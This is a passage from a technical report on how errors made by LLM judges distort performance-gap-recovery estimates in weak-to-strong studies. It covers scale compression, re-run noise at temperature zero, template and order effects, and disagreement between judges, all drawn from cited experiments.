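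If judges show the same pattern across the arms of a weak-to-strong study, they will overrate the ceiling most and the supervisor least. Some of this error would cancel in the ratio, but the coding results give no reason to expect the student's share to be exactly proportional. The direction of the error is also uncertain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of shared mistakes, found that judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own family.

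A judge can have high overall accuracy and still make errors at different rates across the conditions being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then followed up with prompts ranging from a neutral request to reconsider to a claim that the thing really existed. An automatic scorer flagged replies that made unsupported claims. Its F1, a summary of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.916 over all replies. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the replies that made no such claim, depending on the follow-up. On 300 matched cases, it measured a 9.3-point difference between two follow-ups, while a reference rater found a 2.3-point difference.

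That reference rater was itself a language model, and with 48 replies per follow-up, a test could not rule out equal false-alarm rates (p = 0.11). The seven-point discrepancy on the matched cases is better established, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8 points. Crayton compared prompts instead of models, but in both cases the error in a comparison is the difference between the errors on its two sides, which a pooled figure does not show.

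### Rating scales that flatten near the top

A judge that applies the same rule to every arm can still distort PGR if its ratings don't rise linearly with quality. Ratings from 1 to 10 are prone to this. Suppose the supervisor's answers all deserve 6, the student's 7.8 and the ceiling's 9, for a PGR of 1.8 / 3, or 0.6. The judge rates correctly up to 7 but adds only half a point for each point of quality above that. The ratings are then 6, 7.4 and 8, and PGR is 1.4 / 2, or 0.7.

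The judge has compressed the gap between student and ceiling more than the gap between supervisor and student. Any scale that flattens towards the top does this and makes PGR too high, while one that steepens makes PGR too low. Both distortions preserve the order of the models, so checking that the judge ranks them correctly will not reveal the problem.

Judges' ratings often bunch together at the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges often gave preferred answers more than 8 out of 10 and rejected answers only slightly less. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. The amount of bunching depends on the judge. When language models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges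 put most of their scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale.

High ratings may also be deserved. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores for reference translations and summaries with their scores for real systems' output. Every judge scored the real output lower on average and with a wider spread, so the reference scores bunched together at least partly because the reference texts were uniformly good.

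Compression doesn't affect PGR if it is even. A judge that squeezes all ratings evenly into half the scale follows a straight line with a slope of one half, which leaves PGR unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges scored exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average they gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than human raters did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. A straight line with a shallow slope could produce both numbers, even though the compression is strong. To predict the effect on PGR, a researcher would need to know whether the line bends between the supervisor's score and the ceiling's.

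### Telling prompts apart and telling answers apart

Ratings vary between prompts, because some prompts get poor answers from every model, and within a prompt, because some answers are better than others. Differences between prompts largely cancel when all arms answer the same prompts, so PGR depends on how well the judge can distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Judges tend to be worse at this than their overall agreement with human or other reference scores suggests.

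Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. One of the three was generated with a different system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model). GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and each answer also had a reference score.

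The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so much of the apparent agreement was about which prompts got good answers. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons.

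The study then used the judge for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. It measured success as

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

This measure has the same form as PGR, with random choice replacing the supervisor, the judge's choice replacing the student, and the best available answer replacing the ceiling. Recovery was 21% (interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

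As with PGR, the result depends heavily on the size of the gap. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge did not get better at telling apart the four similar answers. A validation set with many obvious failures can therefore make a judge seem suitable for a narrow-gap study when it is not.

All five judges tested on 500 prompts showed this weakness, but to different extents. Each judge's correlation within prompts was lower than its overall correlation, and recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. Asking for a direct choice between two answers sometimes helped. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in small trials, with 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, comparing all pairs among four answers led to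 lower recovery than scoring each answer separately.

Best-of-N selection needs the right choice on each prompt, while PGR needs only the right averages, and a weak signal can add up over hundreds of prompts. A recovery of 21% therefore does not mean that a judged PGR is 79% wrong. Landesberg accepts that overall measures of agreement can suit comparisons of whole models. The slope within prompts, which was 0.18, is more useful for PGR. If one answer's reference score was 0.10 higher than another's for the same prompt, the judge's score was on average only 0.018 higher. Noise in the reference scores probably explains part of the low slope. If the slope is the same for all arms and prompts, it cancels like b and only reduces precision.

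However, the slope may well differ between prompts, and then PGR can be wrong even if the judge treats all arms alike on each prompt. Suppose the student's six-point gain in the narrow example comes from prompts that are easy to judge, with b = 0.8, and the remaining four points, which only the ceiling achieves, come from harder prompts, with b = 0.5. The measured gain is then 0.048, the measured gap is 0.048 + 0.020 = 0.068, and the measured PGR is 0.71 instead of 0.6.

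Li found a difference of this sort in 1,106 recorded attempts by web-browsing agents, which experts had marked as successes or failures. b was 0.67 on tasks where two agents had the same outcome and 0.55 on tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. Only the second group of tasks contributes to a difference between two models' success rates, so a judge's average b can overstate how much of the gap the judge preserves.

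## Experiments that run the same judge again

Re-run noise changes each time a judge runs, unlike the judge's biases, so researchers can measure it directly by giving the judge the same answers again and counting the verdicts that differ. None of the experiments below trains a student or reports a PGR, so any effect on PGR has to be calculated from their figures.

### Why a judge at temperature zero can change its verdict

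A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output. In practice the output often varies, because the probabilities shift slightly from run to run.

The shift comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Language models add up very long lists of numbers, and the order can vary. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests from several users together in batches, and that the programs running on the graphics processor add numbers in an order that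 depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model writes, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. A judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict writes more tokens, so there are more points at which its output can change.

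Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines Lab post which argues that the main cause is the changing load on the server. An older explanation was that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the post argues that a model's usual computations rarely depend on that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise notes that a computation can repeat exactly within one batch size and still differ between batch sizes. The best evidence for this account comes from programs written to add in the same order whatever the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that their output is repeatable, with an average slowdown of about 34%. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the number and type of processors, and the precision of the arithmetic, also changed models' answers at temperature zero.

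These causes are well established for software that researchers can run and modify. For commercial judges they are only likely explanations, because outsiders can see a judge's output but not how the server computes it. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, may have another source of variation. The hypothesis is that other users' requests in the same batch affect which sub-networks a token reaches. Fixing the random seed prevents none of this, because a seed controls only random draws. *MÖVE* set both a seed and temperature zero for GPT-4o Mini, and the scores still varied.

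### How often verdicts change

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four judges at temperature zero: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. "Pinned" means that each judge's version stayed the same throughout. Ten candidate models answered the prompts of three benchmarks once, and Ayyagari stored the answers so that only the judging could vary. Each judge then judged the stored answers ten times.

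On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model and declared a win, loss or tie. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the flip rate is the share of those pairs whose verdicts differ, averaged over all comparisons. On MT-Bench, the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. There the flip rate measures how often two runs disagree about which of two candidates did better on a question, or whether the candidates tied.

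| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first-turn questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts about 40 times as often as Haiku. Ayyagari did not switch off caching, in which a server returns a stored reply instead of running the model again, so all the rates are lower bounds. Caching may also have affected some judges more than others, which might explain part of the difference.

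The verdict changes were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two randomly chosen runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which produces the overall disagreement rate of 4.94%. Only 26% of these comparisons had a single dissenting run, and half had a split of seven to three or closer. The other judges' disagreement rates on such comparisons were similar, from 34% to 40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they gave mixed verdicts on.

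The number of close comparisons depends on the answers as well as the judge. In a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Ayyagari asked the judges to compare answers from two related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. Haiku's flip rate was 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main study, where the judges compared each candidate with an early version of GPT-4, which many candidates probably beat easily. The pilot also used a different answer format, so the closer match may not explain the whole increase.

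*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of similarity more systematically. Judges received six answers per question, either from six models of very different strength or all from one model. They contradicted themselves roughly three times as often on the answers from one model. The paper counts a contradiction when a judge's preference fails to reverse after the two answers swap places, so its measure combines randomness with a preference for the first or second position. Still, both experiments suggest that judges would flip more often than the table shows in a weak-to-strong study with closely matched arms and a reference model of similar quality.

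### Why averages move much less

Despite the flips, Ayyagari's averages were stable. No candidate switched between beating the reference model overall and losing to it across the judges' ten runs, and each judge ranked the same candidate first every time.

The size of the noise explains why. If a judge gives an answer a win with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p). For a verdict of win or loss, the variance due to the judge is therefore half the flip rate. At 4.94% it is 0.0247 per prompt. Over 500 prompts, this gives a standard error of √(0.0247 / 500), or 0.7 percentage points of win rate. (Ties make the true figure a little smaller, because a change from a win to a tie costs only half a point.)

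An error of 0.7 points can still reverse the order of two models with close win rates. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 0.396 and 0.393 on AlpacaEval 2. With Gemini's flip rate of 5.29% and 805 prompts, judge noise gives the difference between them a standard error of about 0.8 points, which should reverse their order in 36% of runs. Gemini reversed it in four out of ten runs. The Sonnet judges changed more of the ranking. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on the top three models more than half the time.

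Variation between prompts made the rankings more uncertain than variation between judge runs did. Ayyagari tested the nine pairs of neighbours in each ten-model ranking with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. A pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, redrawing only the judge's runs left three pairs unresolved, while redrawing only the prompts left six, as did redrawing both. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding judge noise to prompt variation left at most one more pair unresolved.

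Other teams have also found that average scores change little when the same judge grades again. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 120 professional questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They collected three sets of answers from each chatbot and graded each set three times. Grading the same answers again changed a chatbot's accuracy by 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points (one standard deviation), while collecting new answers changed it by 0.25 to 0.45 points, or 1.6 to 3.1 times as much. They conclude that a limited budget is better spent on new answers than on repeated grading.

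For *MÖVE*, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. These intervals are narrow compared with the gap between the best and worst of the 39 models, but about as wide as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to score the answers of five models three times in *MTMCS-Bench*, a safety test for models that handle images. Of the 20 standard deviations they report, 16 are below 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the largest is 0.066. They consider this variation minor compared with the differences between models.

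The table shows all four sets of results as the typical change in a model's average score when the judge runs again. The first and third rows are calculated from the flip rates and from the variation in single scores.

| Test | Runs | Change in average, as a percentage of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari, win rates | 10 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Shaik and colleagues | 3 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| *MÖVE* | 10 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
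| Liu and colleagues | 3 | 0.1 to 1.6 |

In most of these tests the average moved by less than one percent of the scale. Whether that is negligible depends on the size of the gap. An error of 0.7 points in the student's score changes PGR by 0.07 in the narrow example and by less than 0.02 in the wide one.

None of the four tests measured variation from the training seed. Ayyagari, *MÖVE* and Liu and colleagues also reused the same answers, so their results exclude the variation that appears when a model answers again. Shaik and colleagues included that variation, but their judge was a majority vote of three models on 5,414 separate factual claims, which suppresses much of the noise that a single judge would show on a single overall verdict. They also had only three sets of answers per chatbot. A standard deviation from three values has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times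 the estimate, so the ratio of 1.6 to 3.1 is a rough guide.

The largest figure from Liu and colleagues, for the safety scores of the small model LLaVA 1.6, is also a reason to doubt that judge noise always averages out. If each run covered all 752 of the benchmark's scenarios and the errors were independent, the typical error on a single answer would have to be about 1.8 points, close to the maximum of 2 that a scale from 1 to 5 allows. Either the runs covered fewer answers, or something shifted many scores in the same run together. Adding prompts would not reduce such a shift. It would cancel in PGR if it affected all three arms equally, which is a reason to judge them in the same session instead of reusing a ceiling score from months before.

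### What repeated judging buys

Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times. The gain in precision is small. A win rate near one half has a variance of 0.25 per prompt, and at Gemini's flip rate of 4.94% the judge accounts for 0.0247 of that, or about 10%. Averaging five runs removes four fifths of the judge's part:

0.25 − 0.8 × 0.0247 = 0.230

The standard error therefore drops by only 4%. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce it by just 5%, because the rest of the variance comes from the prompts and answers, which stay the same. Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error by 29%. One run on 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 judge calls per arm, compared with 2,500 for five runs on 500 prompts, though each arm needs another 500 answers.

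The judge's share of the variance is larger when a study compares two arms on the same prompts, because the shared effect of prompt difficulty cancels but the judge's random errors do not. If each arm's verdicts have a variance of 0.25 and the two arms have a correlation r, the difference between them has a variance of 0.5 × (1 − r) per prompt. The judge contributes 2 × 0.0247 = 0.0494 to that variance, whatever r is.

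| Correlation between arms | Judge's share of the variance | Reduction in standard error from five runs | Reduction from twice the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 8% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 22% | 29% |

Repeated judging becomes worthwhile at a correlation as high as 0.8, though the correlation is probably lower for models that write their own answers. A higher flip rate also makes repeated judging more useful. At Sonnet 4.5's rate of 9.71% on AlpacaEval 2, with a correlation of 0.5, the judge's share of the variance would be 39% and five runs would cut the standard error by 17%.

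These shares also apply to PGR if the judge is equally noisy on all three arms. The variance formula for PGR then gives the standard error that judge noise alone would cause in the narrow and wide examples.

| Flip rate | Narrow gap (D = 0.10) | Wide gap (D = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (Haiku, Arena-Hard) | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 4.94% (Gemini, Arena-Hard) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 9.71% (Sonnet 4.5, AlpacaEval 2) | 0.12 | 0.03 |

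In the narrow example, the total standard error was 0.27 with independent arms and 0.19 with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Judging every arm five times with a judge like Gemini would lower these figures to 0.26 and 0.18, while doubling the prompts would lower them to 0.19 and 0.14. When the gap is small, repeated judging therefore does little to reduce the error unless the judge is unusually inconsistent.

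When researchers have no more prompts to add, they can sample several answers to each prompt from each arm and judge each answer once. Judging five answers once each takes as many judge calls as judging one answer five times, but it averages out the variation in the answers as well as the judge's noise. Results from Shaik and colleagues suggest that the variation in the answers may be larger than the judge's noise.

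A second run is still useful for measuring the flip rate, which is how often the judge changes its verdict between runs. If the true rate is 5%, two runs on 500 prompts estimate it with a standard error of about one percentage point, which is enough to decide whether further runs would help. Software that makes the judge repeat itself exactly would hide the flip rate. It makes a result reproducible, but the verdict on a close call is still arbitrary, and the uncertainty in PGR is no smaller than after one ordinary run.

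### Errors that repetition does not reveal

A judge can give the same result on every run and still be wrong. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3 235B in all ten runs, while each of the three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher in all ten. Gemini may have favoured its own writing. Another possible cause, which Ayyagari points out, is that a length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how severely they treat unfinished ones.

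Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. Since Ayyagari chose the pairs, these counts don't give a general failure rate. Across whole rankings, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 put about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, but only about one on AlpacaEval 2. Even Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, disagreed on about five pairs on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the judges' average ratings ranged from 7.64 for Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 for Gemini. A constant offset between two judges would leave PGR unchanged, but an average of 9.58 out of 10 leaves little room for a student and its ceiling to score differently.

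Missing verdicts are another source of error. In the pilot, the judges wrote a free-text explanation that ended with the verdict, which a program then tried to extract. The program failed to find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini's replies but almost always found one in Haiku's. Gemini sometimes kept writing until it reached the length limit, which Ayyagari attributes to repetitive loops and to the very small reasoning allowance in the pilot's settings. In the main study, each judge had to fill in separate fields for the explanation and the verdict, and at least 99.8% of the verdicts were usable.

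Dropping unreadable replies does not bias the average if they are a random sample. Ayyagari found no particular group of prompts behind the failures, but the pilot did not test whether the failures depend on which model wrote the answer, as they could in a PGR study. Suppose the judge returns no verdict on 24% of the student's answers in the narrow example, and those answers would have won 50% of the time. The student's win rate on the remaining answers is then 0.447 instead of 0.46, and if the other two scores are correct, PGR falls from 0.6 to 0.47. If the judge keeps failing on the same answers, repeating the run would give much the same result.

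## Experiments that change the judge's instructions

Re-run noise averages out over many prompts, but the effect of the judge template does not, because the same template applies to every prompt. If its wording makes the judge stricter with informal answers, that strictness affects every informal answer, however often the judge runs. To see the effect, researchers have to keep the answers fixed and change the template.

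*The Coin Flip Judge?* ran a small experiment with two judges, 10 questions and two instruction templates that had the same meaning. Each judge compared the answers to each question 20 times under each template. The majority verdict differed between the templates in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Twenty runs average out most re-run noise, so the wording probably caused most of these reversals, though a majority of 11 to 9 could still change by chance.

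### Four experiments with fixed answers

Four larger studies cover more judges and templates. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) words each instruction in two ways and repeats each wording, which separates the effect of wording from re-run noise. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compares five wordings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varies the rating scale and the amount of detail. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wording and changes only the order of the scores or criteria in the rubric.

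| Study | Judges | Templates | Effect on verdicts or scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 25 | 2 per item | Agreement 3.4 to 18.1 points lower than on a plain re-run | Not measured |
| Subasic and colleagues | 5 | 5 per task | Agreement beyond chance falls from 0.89 to 0.40 or lower | Models change places in 0% to 43% of template comparisons |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 10 | 12 for ratings | Changing the scale shifts average ratings by up to 0.93 on a 1-to-7 scale | Not measured |
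| Xu and colleagues | 6 | 10 orders of scores, 8 or 12 of criteria | Changing the order of criteria shifts a criterion's average by up to 0.80 on a 1-to-5 scale | Best of four answers changes on 15% to 41% of prompts |

Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Haiku repeated its own rating 99.8% of the time when the instructions had the same wording, but only 79.2% of the time when they were reworded. Re-running Haiku without rewording the instructions would have made it look almost perfectly reliable. Across judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on whether a statement was true, 4.5 on which of two replies was better and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant. Much of the drop on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points.

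Win rates therefore seem less sensitive to wording than ratings do. However, a loss of agreement doesn't show how far an average moves. If rewording changes 22 of the student's 500 verdicts, about 4.5%, and 11 changes go each way, the win rate stays the same. If 16 go against the student and 6 in its favour, the student has a net loss of ten wins, enough to lower PGR from 0.6 to 0.4 in the narrow example.

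Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Five runs of one wording had a kappa of 0.89. Across five wordings, they report one average of 0.40 and another of 0.24. Some of this drop may reflect differences in meaning, since human annotators rated the wordings' equivalence at only 76 out of 100. The comparison also depends on temperature, since repeated runs of a single wording had a kappa of only 0.39 when the temperature was 0.7 instead of nearly zero.

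They also ranked four models under each wording, with 100 answers per task. On factual questions from SQuAD v2, models changed places in 43% of the comparisons between templates, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. On one open-ended dialogue task, the ranking never changed, even though agreement on individual verdicts was lower for that kind of open-ended rating (0.28) than for factual correctness (0.47). A template can change many verdicts and still move all the models' averages together, while models with similar scores can swap places when only a few verdicts change.

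### Scales, reference answers and reasoning

Most of the effect of the rating scale in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment came from the −3 to 3 scale. Judges overrated toxicity on it, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Changing the scale shifted average toxicity ratings by 0.19 points, but by only 0.07 when this scale was excluded. For sentiment the shift was 0.06. The scale may matter more for open-ended answers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores agreed well across scales on toxicity but much less on conversations and summaries.

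In their other task, the judge saw a question, an answer and the correct answer, and decided whether the answer was right. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the template, but detailed instructions made judges stricter. The share of errors in which the judge passed a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. With 21 errors in 600 verdicts, this lowers the pass rate by about two percentage points. One model wrote all 600 answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the pass rates of three arms would fall equally.

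Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against usually helps. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) concluded that agreement with humans requires both reference answers and descriptions of what each score means. Once the criteria were detailed, asking the judge to reason before its verdict added little. Reasoning can even do harm, as in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), where judges comparing two answers made fewer extreme changes to their judgments after the order was swapped if they did not reason first.

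### Answer order

When a judge compares two answers, the template also determines which one comes first. *BayesJudge* (2026) presented pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and for 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. The same judge changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between Ayyagari's runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and it favoured the second summary less consistently.

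If the arms' answers always come second, after the reference model's, a preference for the second answer raises W, S and C, but the increase may differ between arms. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found judges that always declared a tie between identical plain answers but were sensitive to order when one answer contained what looked like citations. If a student learned to add such citations from its supervisor and the ceiling did not, answer order would affect their scores differently.

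### Three templates and three PGRs

The table shows how three templates might score the same answers in the narrow example. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Template | W | S | C | Gap D | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rubric | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Short instruction | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Lenient rubric | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

Compared with the short instruction, the strict rubric lowers every arm by ten points and the student by two more. The lenient rubric raises every arm by ten points and the student by three more. The ten-point shifts cancel in PGR, so the whole spread from 0.4 to 0.9 comes from the student's extra two and three points, which are net changes of 10 and 15 verdicts out of 500. With the wide gap, the same extra points would give PGRs of 0.55 and 0.68.

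All three templates rank the arms in the same order, although their PGRs differ. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* rescored mathematical solutions with two other templates that used different scales, and the new rankings correlated with the originals at above 0.9. That suggests that changing the template shifts all arms by mostly the same amount, but it would not rule out a two-point change for one arm.

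With 50,000 prompts, the 95% interval for each template's PGR would extend about 0.05 or 0.06 on either side, and the three intervals would not overlap. With 500 prompts, re-run noise could account for some of the spread. At a flip rate of 5%, re-run noise alone gives the difference between two PGRs a standard error of about 0.13. Equivalent templates could therefore produce PGRs of 0.4 and 0.6, but almost certainly not 0.4 and 0.9.

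### What the remedies achieve

Choosing the template before seeing any results stops researchers from picking the one with the best PGR. If PGRs vary between templates with a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the table, picking the highest of three inflates the result by about 0.2 on average. But a template chosen in advance may still be the one that gives a PGR of 0.9.

Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes a simple preference for one position, but doubles the number of judgments. A pair on which the judge always picks the second answer then counts as half a win and provides no information about the arm. If order decides 20% of the comparisons for every arm, the measured gap shrinks by roughly a fifth, as with any other uniform judge error. Rubric order has a similar remedy that takes less compute. Xu and colleagues found that random orders worked about as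 well as carefully balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders produced about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders did.

Averaging a judge's scores over different versions of its template can improve agreement with humans more than repeating one version. Subasic and colleagues found that, across three datasets, judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.42 to 0.49 using the standard template and at 0.54 to 0.55 when averaged over five templates. They acknowledge that repeated judging alone might explain part of the gain. Xu and colleagues controlled for this by comparing ten different rubric orders with ten runs of one order. The different orders agreed significantly better with humans in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly worse.

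Researchers can average over templates in a PGR study by averaging each arm's scores and then computing one ratio, so that a template with a tiny gap cannot dominate the result. In the example, this gives 0.63. The next table shows the approximate standard error of PGR for several designs, assuming the template spread above and a correlation of 0.5 between arms.

| Design | Judge calls per arm | Standard error of PGR |
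|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one template | 500 | 0.32 |
| 1,500 prompts, one template | 1,500 | 0.27 |
| 500 prompts, three templates on each | 1,500 | 0.24 |
| 1,500 prompts, each template on a third of them | 1,500 | 0.18 |

With a single template, even unlimited prompts would leave a standard error of 0.25. The last design is the most precise because it averages over both prompts and templates, though it needs another 1,000 answers from each arm. For any one prompt, all three arms should use the same template, because otherwise the shifts they share will not cancel.

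Subasic and colleagues got even better agreement with humans by keeping only scores on which more than half of the templates agreed. But on tasks with more than two possible scores, only 59% of cases had such a majority. A PGR study that dropped the rest could drop different prompts for each arm, which creates the same risk as the missing verdicts in Ayyagari's pilot.

The range, here 0.4 to 0.9, shows readers that the template matters, but it is not a confidence interval and tends to widen as researchers add templates. Three templates are too few to measure the spread well. If they were a random sample of reasonable templates, the 95% interval for the average PGR over all such templates would run from about 0 to 1.26, before allowing for any variation between prompts.

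A narrow range of results across different instructions is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge may ignore its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a rubric, but the verdict reversed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

### Screening out poor templates

Some templates are worse than others, and including them in the average adds their errors to the result. Examples are templates that use the −3 to 3 scale or a rubric with undefined scores. Researchers can address this by comparing each template's verdicts with human labels before computing any PGR, then averaging over only the templates that pass this check.

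Screening will rarely leave only one template. In Subasic and colleagues' comparison of five templates, the best and the standard template differed by at most 0.02 in their correlation with human scores, too little to rank the five reliably. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), omitting the list of valid scores from the template changed about 30% of scores by one point, while overall agreement with humans stayed largely stable. Templates that pass the same screening test can therefore give different PGRs.

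The human labels should cover answers from all three arms, and detecting a small error that affects only one arm takes many labels. Suppose a template gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers, with the errors split almost evenly between false wins and false losses. With 100 labelled answers from an arm, the estimate of its net error has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so a two-point bias would go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,000 labels per arm. A small set of human labels can therefore identify a broken template, but it cannot show that the remaining templates have the same net error on every arm.

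Researchers also have to repeat the screening for each judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, translating the instructions into the language of the answers raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave to the same texts by 0.32. Across all nine prompting strategies, the interaction between judge and strategy explained 5.6% of the variance in scores, while strategy alone explained 1.2%.

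## Experiments that replace one judge with another or with a panel

A judge can give the same verdict under every template and still disagree with a different model. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) measured both how consistent each judge was with itself and how well the judges agreed with each other on the same answers. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. Each judge then rescored them three times at temperature zero, with a new random seed each time.

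The study reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference, usually squared, between scores for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the data, whichever answers they belong to. Alpha is 1 when all scores for an answer match and 0 when they differ as much as scores picked at random. With squared differences, if two scores for one answer typically differ by one point and two random scores by two, alpha is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

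| Scores compared | Alpha | 1 − alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus, three runs | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three runs | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, three runs | 0.877 | 0.123 |
| The three judges with each other | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.24 |

On average, scores from different judges among the three differed three to four times as much as repeat scores from the same judge. Re-run noise explains some of the disagreement between judges, but roughly two thirds to three quarters of it would remain even with unlimited re-runs. These figures are rough because there were only 15 answers, which leaves the panel's alpha in the original scoring (0.77) with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.91.

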